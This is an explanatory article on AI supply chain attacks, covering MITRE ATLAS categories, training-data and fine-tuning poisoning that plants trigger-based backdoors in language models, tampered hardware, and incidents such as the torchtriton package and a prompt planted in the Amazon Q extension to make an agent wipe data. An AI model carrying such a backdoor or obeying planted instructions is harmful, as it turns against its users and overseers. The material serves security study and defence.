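# AI supply chain compromise: models, datasets, dependencies, containers, agent skills and MCP servers

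## The parts of an AI supply chain and the six ways in

In an AI supply chain compromise, an attacker gets into an AI system by tampering with a part that its builders took from outside. The AI supply chain consists of all such parts and the channels that deliver them. The parts are chips, training data, models, software packages, container images and, since models began to carry out tasks with tools, those tools. Few organisations make more than one or two of these themselves. One maker may supply thousands of users, so a single change at the source can reach all of them.

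Attacks on software supply chains are older than modern AI, and much of AI supply chain security is ordinary software security. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, tells organisations that their usual precautions for new software, systems and datasets also apply to AI components. But some AI components are unlike ordinary software. A model is a large file of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell how it will behave by reading them. An instruction file for an AI agent is written in plain prose, and the agent may act on it.

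### One coding assistant, part by part

A company that does not want to send its source code to an outside provider might build its own coding assistant. The assistant would be an agent, which is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often with its user's permissions. It would read and change a project's files and run the tests. The company would write very little of the assistant itself. The products below are examples.

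The assistant runs on graphics processors that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures. The company gets them inside servers or rents them from a cloud provider. Their drivers and firmware, the low-level software that lets the rest of the machine use them, come as downloads. The Australian Signals Directorate counts this software among the additional points of attack that specialised AI chips bring.

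The next part is the model. Alibaba publishes the Qwen Coder models, whose weights (the numbers that training produced) anyone may download from Hugging Face. Hugging Face is a registry, a public or private store of downloadable components, and holds both models and datasets. A model from a registry could carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

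The company then trains the model a little further on its own code and a public dataset, such as The Stack, a collection of openly licensed source code that the BigCode research project gathered from public repositories and put on Hugging Face. Everyone who wrote code in those repositories is then an indirect supplier. If the company pays an outside firm to label or grade training examples, that firm is a supplier too. Any of these suppliers could attempt poisoning, which means altering training data or a component so that a system built on it behaves as the attacker wants.

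The company installs vLLM to serve the model to its programmers. vLLM is an open-source program that began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company gets it from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. vLLM needs PyTorch, a framework that Meta created and an independent foundation now oversees, and PyTorch needs other packages. A package that other software needs is called a dependency. The command that installs vLLM also installs all its dependencies automatically, including many that nobody at the company has heard of.

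To avoid repeating that installation on every server, the company uses a container image, a file that packs a program with everything it needs to run. The vLLM project offers one on Docker Hub, a public registry of images. The company adds its model and stores the result in a private container registry under a name and a tag. An automated pipeline then fetches whatever image currently has that tag.

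The assistant also needs tools to do its work. An MCP server is a program that offers them to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Microsoft publishes one that lets an agent operate a web browser and distributes it through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Last, a programmer adds an agent skill, which is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a task such as preparing a software release. The skill might come from ClawHub, a public registry that developed around the agent OpenClaw, and its author might be a well-known firm or a stranger with an account.

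A company that rents a finished assistant still faces these risks, because the same parts exist on the provider's side, where the customer cannot see them. The Australian Signals Directorate lists third-party services as a separate part of the supply chain and notes that a provider's weaknesses may come from its own suppliers.

### ATLAS and its six sub-techniques

The most detailed public classification of these attacks is probably ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the United States government. MITRE (2023) describes it as a knowledge base that draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. Both catalogues group attacks by tactic, the attacker's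 goal at a given stage, and then by technique, a way of achieving that goal. A sub-technique is a particular form of a technique.

ATLAS grew from 30 techniques and 13 case studies when its website launched in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021) to 66 techniques and 33 case studies by September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it has since moved to monthly releases. They also thank sixteen organisations for contributions, including large banks, Microsoft, and the security vendors CrowdStrike and Fortinet. The catalogue therefore partly reflects what its contributors come across and choose to submit.

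In the July 2026 release, MITRE (2026) defines the technique AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) as gaining initial access to a system by compromising the parts of the supply chain that are unique to AI. Initial access is the stage of an attack when the attacker first gets into the victim's system. The technique has six sub-techniques.

| Sub-technique | What the attacker does | Added | Maturity label |
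|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Disrupts or manipulates the supply of the chips and devices on which models run | May 2021 | Feasible |
| AI Software | Targets the packages that people use to build and run AI systems, or the dependencies of those packages | May 2021 | Realized |
| Data | Poisons a dataset or its labels, or hides ordinary malware in it | May 2021 | Realized |
| Model | Puts malware or harmful behaviour into a model that others download and build on | May 2021 | Realized |
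| Container Registry | Overwrites an image in the victim's container registry with a manipulated one | April 2024 | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool | Poisons a tool that an agent uses: its description, its code or the responses it returns | March 2026 | Realized |

Most parts of the coding assistant are easy to place among the six, but a rented model has no obvious place. Dependencies belong under AI Software, because MITRE's definition includes the "dependency chains" of AI packages, along with configuration files and example notebooks. MCP servers and agent skills both belong under AI Agent Tool. The definition names MCP servers but not skills. However, a companion entry, Poisoned AI Agent Tool, lists skills among the ways a poisoned tool reaches a victim, and refers the reader back to AI Agent Tool for the supply-chain side. AI Software and AI Agent Tool overlap, since an MCP server on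 npm is both a software package and an agent tool, so the number of cases under each heading depends on how the person counting classifies such servers.

The wording for agent tools is still changing. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool* page, which has an earlier version of the definition, mentions malicious code and prompt injection, which is text that a model reads as data but follows as instructions. The July 2026 version adds deliberately poisoned responses at run time. The addition matters because agents can connect to tools that run on someone else's computer, and such a tool may have a harmless description when it is installed but return harmful text a month later.

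The dates in the table show when MITRE wrote each entry, which is a poor guide to when the attacks began. MITRE added the AI Software entry in May 2021, but the PyTorch compromise it cites happened in the last week of December 2022. Attackers had used a poisoned MCP server to steal private data before MITRE added the AI Agent Tool entry.

MITRE introduced the maturity labels in September 2025 to grade the evidence behind each technique. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system. Realized means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

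Under that definition, a single incident is enough for the top grade, Realized, so the grade doesn't show how often a kind of attack happens. Frequency has to come from counts of recorded cases. The grade also covers a whole category without showing which of the attacks in it have occurred. The Data category is graded Realized, but it includes poisoned training examples, corrupted labels and ordinary malware inside a dataset, which differ greatly in difficulty and effect. A low grade may be too low, because an undetected attack on hardware would leave its grade at Feasible.

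Other bodies classify these attacks differently, so the six headings are one convention among several. ATT&CK itself gained AI-focused techniques on 13 October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). On 9 November, NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, released a draft of its own taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with a focus on attacks on agents. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. The Australian guidance uses NIST's categories, not MITRE's.

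### Getting in, and what comes after

Suppose a programmer at the company installs a small Python package that splits source files into pieces for the model to read. The installer fetches the package and its dependencies from PyPI, and one dependency contains an attacker's code. The attacker now has initial access, but perhaps nothing more yet.

AML.T0010 covers only the arrival, and MITRE files the later stages under other tactics. In execution, the attacker's code runs, which may happen when an installation script starts or only when a program first loads the package. In persistence, the attacker keeps a foothold through restarts and changed passwords. The code might, for example, add itself to the list of programs that start with the machine. MITRE divides theft into credential access, in which the code searches the disk for passwords and keys, and exfiltration, in which it sends them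 out. MITRE adds that the attacker sometimes needs a second way in to complete the attack. A model with a backdoor would be a natural example, since the attacker still has to get the trigger into the model's input.

With agents, execution covers more than running a program. MITRE's entry for User Execution covers artifacts that a victim may "load, execute, interpret, or otherwise use". Its examples include chat templates, which arrange a conversation before the model receives it. MITRE notes that such a component can change a model's output or an agent's actions without exploiting any software flaw, because the runtime is using a feature as its designers intended. The text of a skill can do the same, and the skill's folder may contain no program for a virus scanner to examine.

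Theft can also enable another supply chain compromise. The keys stolen from a programmer's machine may include a publishing credential, a key or token that lets its holder release new versions of a component. The thief can then issue a malicious update, a harmful change to a component that was harmless when its users adopted it. Some attackers plan this from the start. They publish a useful package, wait until enough people depend on it, and then release the harmful version, which ATLAS calls a rug pull. In both cases, the users weren't careless when they chose the component, and a check at that time would have found nothing.

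### Malicious and vulnerable components

A malicious component does harm because someone built the harm into it, while a vulnerable component contains a mistake that does no harm until an attacker finds and reaches it. People often confuse the two. In a case study on vulnerabilities in AI libraries, the Australian Signals Directorate reports that several major AI frameworks had critical flaws that could let an attacker steal access tokens or run code. It also reports that in 2024 a compromised AI library installed cryptocurrency-mining malware on its users' machines. Only the malware incident is a supply chain compromise in the sense of AML.T0010, because the framework flaws were mistakes by the frameworks' makers.

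The remedies for vulnerable and malicious packages differ and partly conflict. A company usually fixes a vulnerable package by installing a newer version, the sooner the better, though it may decide to leave the flaw in place for a while if no attacker can reach it. It has to remove a malicious package at once and should assume that the attacker has every password and key the package could read. The remedies conflict because a malicious update arrives through the same channel as fixes. A company that installs each new release within the hour closes known flaws quickly but is also among the first to receive a hijacked release.

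Inspecting a component does not always reveal whether a flaw in it is deliberate. The same Australian guidance lists low-quality or biased data as a risk but assigns it no NIST attack category, because it is not an intentional attack. The guidance also lists degraded performance and bias among the effects of deliberate poisoning, so someone who finds a skewed dataset may be unable to tell whether it was poisoned or is just poor data. An attacker could also plant a flaw that looks like a programmer's mistake.

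### Assessing, refusing and blocking

A defender can also step in at several points as that Python package is installed and used. Posture assessment identifies which components are present and how risky they look. A scanner lists the package and its dependencies, compares them with published records of malware and known flaws, and reports the result without stopping anything. An admission gate is a rule that prevents a component from being installed or loaded because of what an assessment found. For example, the company's internal copy of PyPI will not provide a version that the scanner flagged. Runtime blocking stops a harmful action while the component is being loaded or used. If the running package tries to send keys to an unknown server, security software on the machine cuts the connection.

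These terms matter when reading vendors' figures. A scanner that detected a thousand malicious packages prevented an infection only where a person or a gate acted on its report before the package ran. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, does not yet help much in matching this attack to countermeasures. Its page for the technique, *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, lists none of the artifacts (files and other digital objects) that D3FEND uses to connect attacks with countermeasures, and has a request for readers to contribute some.

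## From 2017: poisoned training data and tampered hardware

Data is probably the oldest of the six routes in the research literature. Long before today's language models, researchers corrupted the training data of spam filters and malware detectors to make them block good messages or let bad ones through. The owner could usually notice because the system performed worse. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described an attack that is harder to notice, in which a model passes its buyer's tests and misbehaves only when the attacker wants it to. The paper was also one of the first to clearly describe this as a supply chain problem.

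### How training ties a trigger to an output

In 2017, training a large image-recognition network could take weeks on many processors, so companies outsourced the work. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a customer sends a trainer the design of a network and gets back its parameters, the numbers that training produces. The customer doesn't fully trust the trainer, so she tests the network on examples she has kept private and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a target.

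Training searches for the parameters that make the total error on the training examples as small as possible:

Θ* = arg min Σ L(F(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, and zᵢ is its label. F(xᵢ) is the network's output, and L is the penalty for a wrong one. A planted example counts as much in this sum as a correctly labelled one. Suppose the trainer takes some photographs of stop signs, adds a yellow sticker to each, labels them as speed limit signs and mixes them in with the rest. The network can match both these labels and the "stop" labels on plain stop signs only if its weights respond to the sticker, so training pushes them that way. The customer's private test won't reveal this, because none of her photographs has the sticker.

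Gu and colleagues tried this first on handwritten digits, with a small mark in the corner of the image as the trigger, and then on American road signs. The backdoored sign reader lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary images and reliably recognised the trigger. They then retrained it to read Swedish signs, as someone who had downloaded it might do. The new model still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present, so the backdoor had partly survived training for a different task. (Backdoors in published models come up again in the section on model files.)

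The attacker in *BadNets* trains the model, and so can change the data, the training settings or even the finished weights by hand. A stranger on the internet can at most try to add some examples to a dataset that someone else will use.

### Two ways into a public dataset

Most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker already controlled some of the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could get that control without breaking into anything.

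One attack exploits the way many large image datasets are distributed, as lists of web addresses rather than the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, is a public list of addresses and captions for about 400 million images. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage dataset makers from distributing the images, so each user downloads them from the original websites, perhaps years after the list was published. By then some website owners have let their domain names expire, and anyone can buy those names and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and its later users see different images at the same address.

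At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000), or the same share of COYO-700M, a similar dataset. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets, according to the paper's text. The table in the revised version, which adds three newer datasets, gives a range of 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day of its release in August 2022, because collecting it had taken nearly a year, long enough for some domains to lapse.

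Carlini and colleagues showed that poisoning a much smaller share than these can work. They trained an image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in their own private copy. They couldn't change the captions, so they chose images whose existing captions suited the attack. They tried to make the model misclassify a particular image as a chosen object, which worked 60% of the time. They also tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a particular image as unsafe, which worked more than 90% of the time.

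They also bought a few lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They found no sign that anyone had actually done this. They looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed since the dataset's release. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, only one domain met both conditions, and its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found none, though they examined only a few thousand of its 5.6 million domains, and their last copy dates from August 2022. A large, crude attack before that date is therefore unlikely, but the search could easily have missed a small one.

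The other attack, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, suits sources that an attacker can't control for long. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but model builders use snapshots of the site rather than the live version. Wikipedia produced these snapshots twice a month by going through its articles in a fixed order. An attacker who can estimate when the snapshot will reach an article can edit the article shortly before then. Editors then correct the live article, but the snapshot permanently keeps the bad version.

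Using public records of earlier snapshots, Carlini and colleagues could work out when an article is copied to within about an hour. About 32% of corrections to English Wikipedia took longer than that. They estimated that malicious edits could have reached the snapshot in 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they accept that nobody would reach these totals in practice, since Wikipedia limits and blocks accounts that edit at such a rate. Those controls would be much less of an obstacle to an attacker targeting a few hundred articles.

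Both routes have partial remedies. Against split-view poisoning, the maker of a dataset can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the picture changes at all. The user's software then discards any picture that doesn't match. Six of the datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, but three datasets released after the paper did not. Checking hashes also discards a lot of good data, because websites routinely resize and recompress their images. Of the 3.3 million images in the smaller dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. The Australian Signals Directorate also points out that a matching checksum shows only that the data is what its source published, so it can't reveal poison that was there before publication.

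Wikipedia could defend against frontrunning by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the one-day delay would let editors catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% in a five-minute window. Neither defense helps much with general web crawls, which have no trusted original to compare against and no editors.

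### How much poison a language model needs

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned text an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training text. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so if the required percentage were fixed, an attacker would need to plant more documents to poison a larger model. Large models would then be fairly safe because of their size.

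*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported evidence against this. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies risks from advanced AI) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those of the two larger sizes, were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb. The rest got half or double that amount. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

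The backdoor was a harmless one that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it right after the main training, whereas most harmful backdoors show up only after further training. They compared the perplexity (roughly, the unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as success.

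The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the 600-million-parameter model trained on about 12 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of its data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, they made up 0.00016%. If the attack had required the same 0.0035% share, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents. At the 0.1% share in the earlier study, it would have needed about 155,000. An individual could write and post 250 web pages in a few weeks, but 155,000 would be a serious undertaking.

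The training formula above probably explains part of why clean text doesn't dilute the poison. Clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to make the model unlearn its response to it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

The pattern held in two other settings. The team took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. The share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The team also poisoned fine-tuning, the later, much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when they included the trigger but refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000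 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The finding is strong for what the team tested, but it does not show that 250 documents can take over any model. The most important of several limitations is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during the main training would survive a realistic version of the fine-tuning and safety training that developers apply before release. The earlier research they cite is inconclusive. In their own German-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

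Another reason is that some developers now train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, and 420,000 tokens would be 0.000003% of that. The experiments went no further than 40 tokens per parameter, and only for the two smaller sizes. The number may well stay roughly constant beyond that, but these results don't show whether it does.

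The experiments also assume that the poisoned documents reach the training set. Developers filter web text for quality, and a simple filter would typically remove hundreds of random tokens in a row. Poison that reads like normal prose would be harder to catch. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in one particular situation, would need more poisoned documents.

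Even so, the result from Souly and colleagues suggests that an attacker could poison far less of Wikipedia than once seemed necessary. They cite an estimate that poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would contaminate about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. If a few hundred documents are enough, the attacker can ignore almost all of Wikipedia and pick articles that few editors watch.

### Labels, graders and dataset files

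A firm that labels data can poison a dataset by assigning wrong labels, without adding any data. It is already inside the supply chain, so it doesn't need a lapsed domain or a well-timed edit. The Data entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) covers this route, in which an attacker can poison a private dataset by changing the labels that an outside service produces.

A labeller is in roughly the opposite position to the domain buyer, who controls the picture but not its caption. A labeller who can't alter the pictures has to use a feature that some of them already contain. For example, if a few hundred photographs of stop signs include a certain kind of graffiti, the labeller could mark just those as speed limit signs.

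For language models, the equivalent of a label is often an example answer or a grade. The company in the previous section might pay contractors to grade its coding assistant's output. A dishonest contractor could give top marks to insecure code whenever the request mentions a particular product. The number of poisoned examples needed may be small here too. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which about 100 poisoned examples made a model treat chosen words as negative. Souly and colleagues also note that researchers know less about how practical it would be to infiltrate such contractors than about poisoning the web.

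Companies usually check labellers by giving some items to two firms, or by mixing in items whose answers the company already knows. This catches careless work and large-scale tampering. It would probably miss a labeller who mislabels only items that contain a rare trigger, unless some of those items happen to be checked.

An attacker who hides malware in a dataset is trying to compromise the computer of whoever opens it, and may have no interest in the model. The malware can be in a script that comes with the dataset to unpack it, or in a file whose format allows it to run code when a program loads it, which is also how malicious model files work. Hugging Face's software for loading datasets supported such scripts until 2025. A malware scanner has some chance of detecting malicious code in a dataset, but almost no chance of detecting a poisoned training example, which is just another picture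 or paragraph.

### What the Realized label for data rests on

MITRE grades the Data entry as Realized, although the entry itself cites no real incident. But ATLAS links its case studies to the techniques they involved, and at least two real incidents are linked to Data.

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations. Users from the message board 4chan coordinated to feed it racist and offensive language, partly through a "repeat after me" function, and it began to say such things to other people unprompted. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. The attack was deliberate, but calling it a supply chain compromise is a stretch, because the attackers used the product as any member of the public could and nobody tampered with a component on its way to Microsoft.

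The other, which MITRE dates to 2020, fits better, because an outsider put bad data into a source that several companies shared. Security companies share malware samples through VirusTotal, an online service, and some use them to train their detectors. Researchers at the security firm McAfee noticed unusually many reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had run a single sample through a tool that rewrites a program's code and uploaded many of the resulting variants. Most of them wouldn't run, yet several vendors' products began to classify them as that ransomware. Nobody knows who did it or why, and the recorded harm is that some products flagged broken files.

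The VirusTotal case makes the label defensible, but there is less evidence for it than a reader might expect. Neither case involved a hidden trigger or a large public dataset of the kind Carlini and colleagues studied. MITRE records that work as an exercise and doesn't link it to the Data sub-technique.

The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency, sounds more certain in its guidance. It writes that joint reporting has confirmed that attackers already poison AI training data, and that other research from 2025 found around 25% of organisations had been victims. The guidance describes no individual case. The 25% figure is hard to accept at face value because hidden triggers are so difficult to detect and many organisations could not tell deliberate poisoning from bad data.

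### Tampered chips and firmware

A hardware attacker can tamper with the machine that does the computation without changing the dataset or the model file. There is less public evidence on tampered hardware than on poisoned training data. MITRE's *Hardware* page in D3FEND has only a two-sentence definition.

An accelerator, such as a graphics processor, keeps a model's weights in memory and multiplies them by the numbers that represent the input. Changing a single bit in a weight can ruin the result. Part of each weight is an exponent, and flipping the wrong bit there turns a small number into an enormous one, which dominates the calculations that follow.

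A more ambitious attacker would want a trigger that activates the attack. To explain backdoors, Gu and colleagues first imagine a second network that runs beside the normal one and overrides its answer when it detects the trigger. They set the idea aside because the customer specifies the network's structure, so the trainer can't add to it. A hardware attacker could in principle build something like that second network into a chip, because the chip's customer can't easily see what circuits it contains.

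A circuit that recognises a trigger inside a model would be hard to design well, because engineers finish a chip's design long before most of the models that will run on it exist. Each model also represents its input in its own way, so a circuit that recognised a trigger in one model would probably miss it in the next. Random errors or a remote off switch would be much easier to build, but also easier to notice once used.

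Firmware and drivers look like the more practical target. An attacker can alter them after the machine has arrived, when it is clear which model it runs. Both can often access the memory that holds the weights, so a malicious version could copy the weights and send them out. Large models take longer to send, which helps defenders somewhat. A 13-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 26 gigabytes, which would take about two and a half days to send at one megabit per second. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends accepting only signed drivers and firmware, checking the software each time a machine starts, and running management traffic on a separate network. Signature checks don't stop an attacker who works for the manufacturer or has stolen its signing key.

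Researchers have built pieces of such attacks. Yang and colleagues (2016), in *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware*, had a processor manufactured with a tiny extra circuit of the sort a dishonest factory could add. An unusual sequence of operations slowly charges the circuit, which, once full, gives the attacker's program full control of the processor. The processor was a general-purpose one, not an AI accelerator. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card of a kind used for AI by accessing neighbouring cells very rapidly. One flipped bit cut the accuracy of image classifiers from about 80% to under 1%. This isn't a supply chain attack, because the attacker runs a program on the same card and doesn't tamper with any component, but it does confirm how small a change a tampered card would need to make.

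Public allegations of hardware tampering have proved little. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server circuit boards made for the American firm Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it. Bloomberg stood by the story but never produced one of the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia sold in China. The regulator published no technical evidence with the summons, and Nvidia said its chips have no backdoors. An outsider can't settle such a dispute by inspecting the chip, because a modern accelerator has tens of billions of transistors and the manufacturer keeps the design secret.

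## From 2022: malicious packages among AI dependencies

A malicious software package can cause harm within minutes of installation, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it. The attacker also doesn't need to know anything about machine learning to write such a package. AI projects are probably attractive targets because they install many packages, often on machines that hold cloud keys and private data.

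### How an installer picks a package, and when its code runs

Python's usual installer, pip, takes a package name and often a version rule, such as "at least version 2". It looks up the available versions in a registry and normally picks the newest one that fits. It then does the same for the package's dependencies, which have version rules of their own, until it has a set that satisfies them all. npm's installer works much the same way. The same command may therefore install different software tomorrow, unless the project keeps a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package.

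The installer selects packages by name, without checking that they come from the intended publisher. If a user tells pip to search two registries, it also doesn't check that each package comes from the intended registry.

A package can run code before anyone uses it, either during installation or when Python starts. During installation, pip may have to run a build script that comes with a Python package's source code, and npm may run a script that compiles part of a package for the user's machine. Whenever Python starts, it reads certain configuration files in its package folder, and these may contain commands. A hijacked release of LiteLLM, a library for calling models from many providers, contained such a file, as users reported in the forum thread *liteLLM compromised?*.

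Blocking installation scripts, a common precaution, wouldn't have stopped any of the three attacks below, because their code ran only when a program imported the package, created a model or opened an editor.

### PyTorch's nightly builds, December 2022

PyTorch publishes nightly builds, which are test versions with the latest changes, in its own registry. In December 2022, the Linux builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch supplied from the same registry. PyTorch had not claimed that name on PyPI.

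Someone else then uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. In its statement of 31 December, PyTorch explains that pip installed this package because PyPI took precedence over PyTorch's own registry. This kind of attack is called dependency confusion. The security researcher Alex Birsan described it in 2021, after using it to get into Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies.

The fake package contained a program that ran when other code imported Triton, a tool for writing code for graphics processors. The program collected the machine name, the username and the environment variables, where programmers often keep keys. It also read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the home directory, skipping large ones. It sent all of this out in encrypted DNS queries. DNS looks up internet addresses, and firewalls often let its traffic through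 because nearly every program needs it.

PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December, five days after the first affected installations. It withdrew the nightly builds that depended on torchtriton, renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. It also asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and hand over the name. PyTorch told anyone who had installed a Linux nightly build with pip that week to uninstall it immediately.

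PyTorch doesn't say how many victims there were. Its stable releases were unaffected. Some people who installed the package never ran the malicious program, because PyTorch doesn't import Triton by default. According to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), the package's creator denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Victims can't verify the deletion, and a harmless demonstration wouldn't have required taking their SSH keys.

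The attacker never broke into PyTorch or PyPI. A PyPI account and an unclaimed name were enough.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Two years later, an attacker got malicious code into the official releases of ultralytics, an AI library that runs the YOLO models, which find objects in images. Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024) puts the library's downloads at almost 60 million.

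Ultralytics used GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts automatically. One script, which ran when an outsider proposed a code change, had more permissions than it needed. It also put text that the outsider controlled into a command without checking it, which let the attacker run commands on the build machine. Ultralytics had fixed this flaw in August 2024 but accidentally reintroduced it ten days after the security notice, according to *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026).

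The attacker used this access to tamper with the build cache, files stored to speed up later builds. When Ultralytics next made a release, its publishing script loaded the tampered files, built version 8.3.41 with them and uploaded it to PyPI. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, relays Ultralytics' statement. The added code, which did not appear in the public source code, downloaded and ran a cryptocurrency miner whenever a program created a YOLO model.

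Users noticed that the release didn't match the source (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). But the next release, 8.3.42, also contained the miner. Ultralytics founder Glenn Jocher said the problem was in "the pypi deployment workflow itself" (TechTarget, *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*). The company stopped automatic releases and published a clean version.

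Two days later, the attacker uploaded two more malicious versions directly to PyPI. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces these to an unrevoked publishing credential, possibly left over from before Ultralytics adopted Trusted Publishing. Under Trusted Publishing, PyPI accepts releases from a particular workflow using short-lived credentials.

Releases made this way can carry a signed record of where they were built. These records helped investigators see that the first two malicious versions came through the project's normal workflow and that the later two did not. They would have been less useful to someone deciding whether to install 8.3.41, because that version's record was genuine and correctly identified the workflow but did not show that the cache had been tampered with.

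Unlike PyTorch's users, who had received a stranger's package under a familiar name, Ultralytics' users received the real package from its real publisher, so checking the name and publisher wouldn't have helped.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its extension for the editor Visual Studio Code had nearly a million installations, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. On 13 July 2025 someone added malicious code to the extension's public repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the attacker used a GitHub credential with inappropriate permissions, which was in the extension's build configuration. The release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

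The vulnerability record *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) states that the planted code ran when the editor launched the extension, then tried to call Amazon Q's command-line tool. TechRadar reports that the code included a prompt and was meant to wipe data. A syntax error made the call fail, and AWS found no changes to its services or to customers' systems. AWS replaced the credential, withdrew the compromised version, released a clean one and told customers to remove the old one.

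In its first account, reposted by thenote.app (2025), AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that no end users were affected. AWS acknowledges in the current bulletin, last updated on 25 July, that it distributed the malicious code to customers.

In this case, the attacker supplied only instructions and relied on an agent already on the victim's machine to carry them out, whereas the Ultralytics attacker had to supply a mining program. Comparing the release with its public source exposed the Ultralytics attack but wouldn't have helped here, because the malicious code was in both. Because of the syntax error, the case doesn't show how well such an attack works, or whether the agent would have refused or asked for confirmation.

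### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers one of these names, anyone who then follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented the problem in 2023. He later published a harmless package under a nonexistent name that models repeatedly recommended, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, according to *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* on Simon Willison's Weblog. Some of those downloads were probably automated copies and scans. The attack is now called slopsquatting, a term Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested in 2025, according to *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

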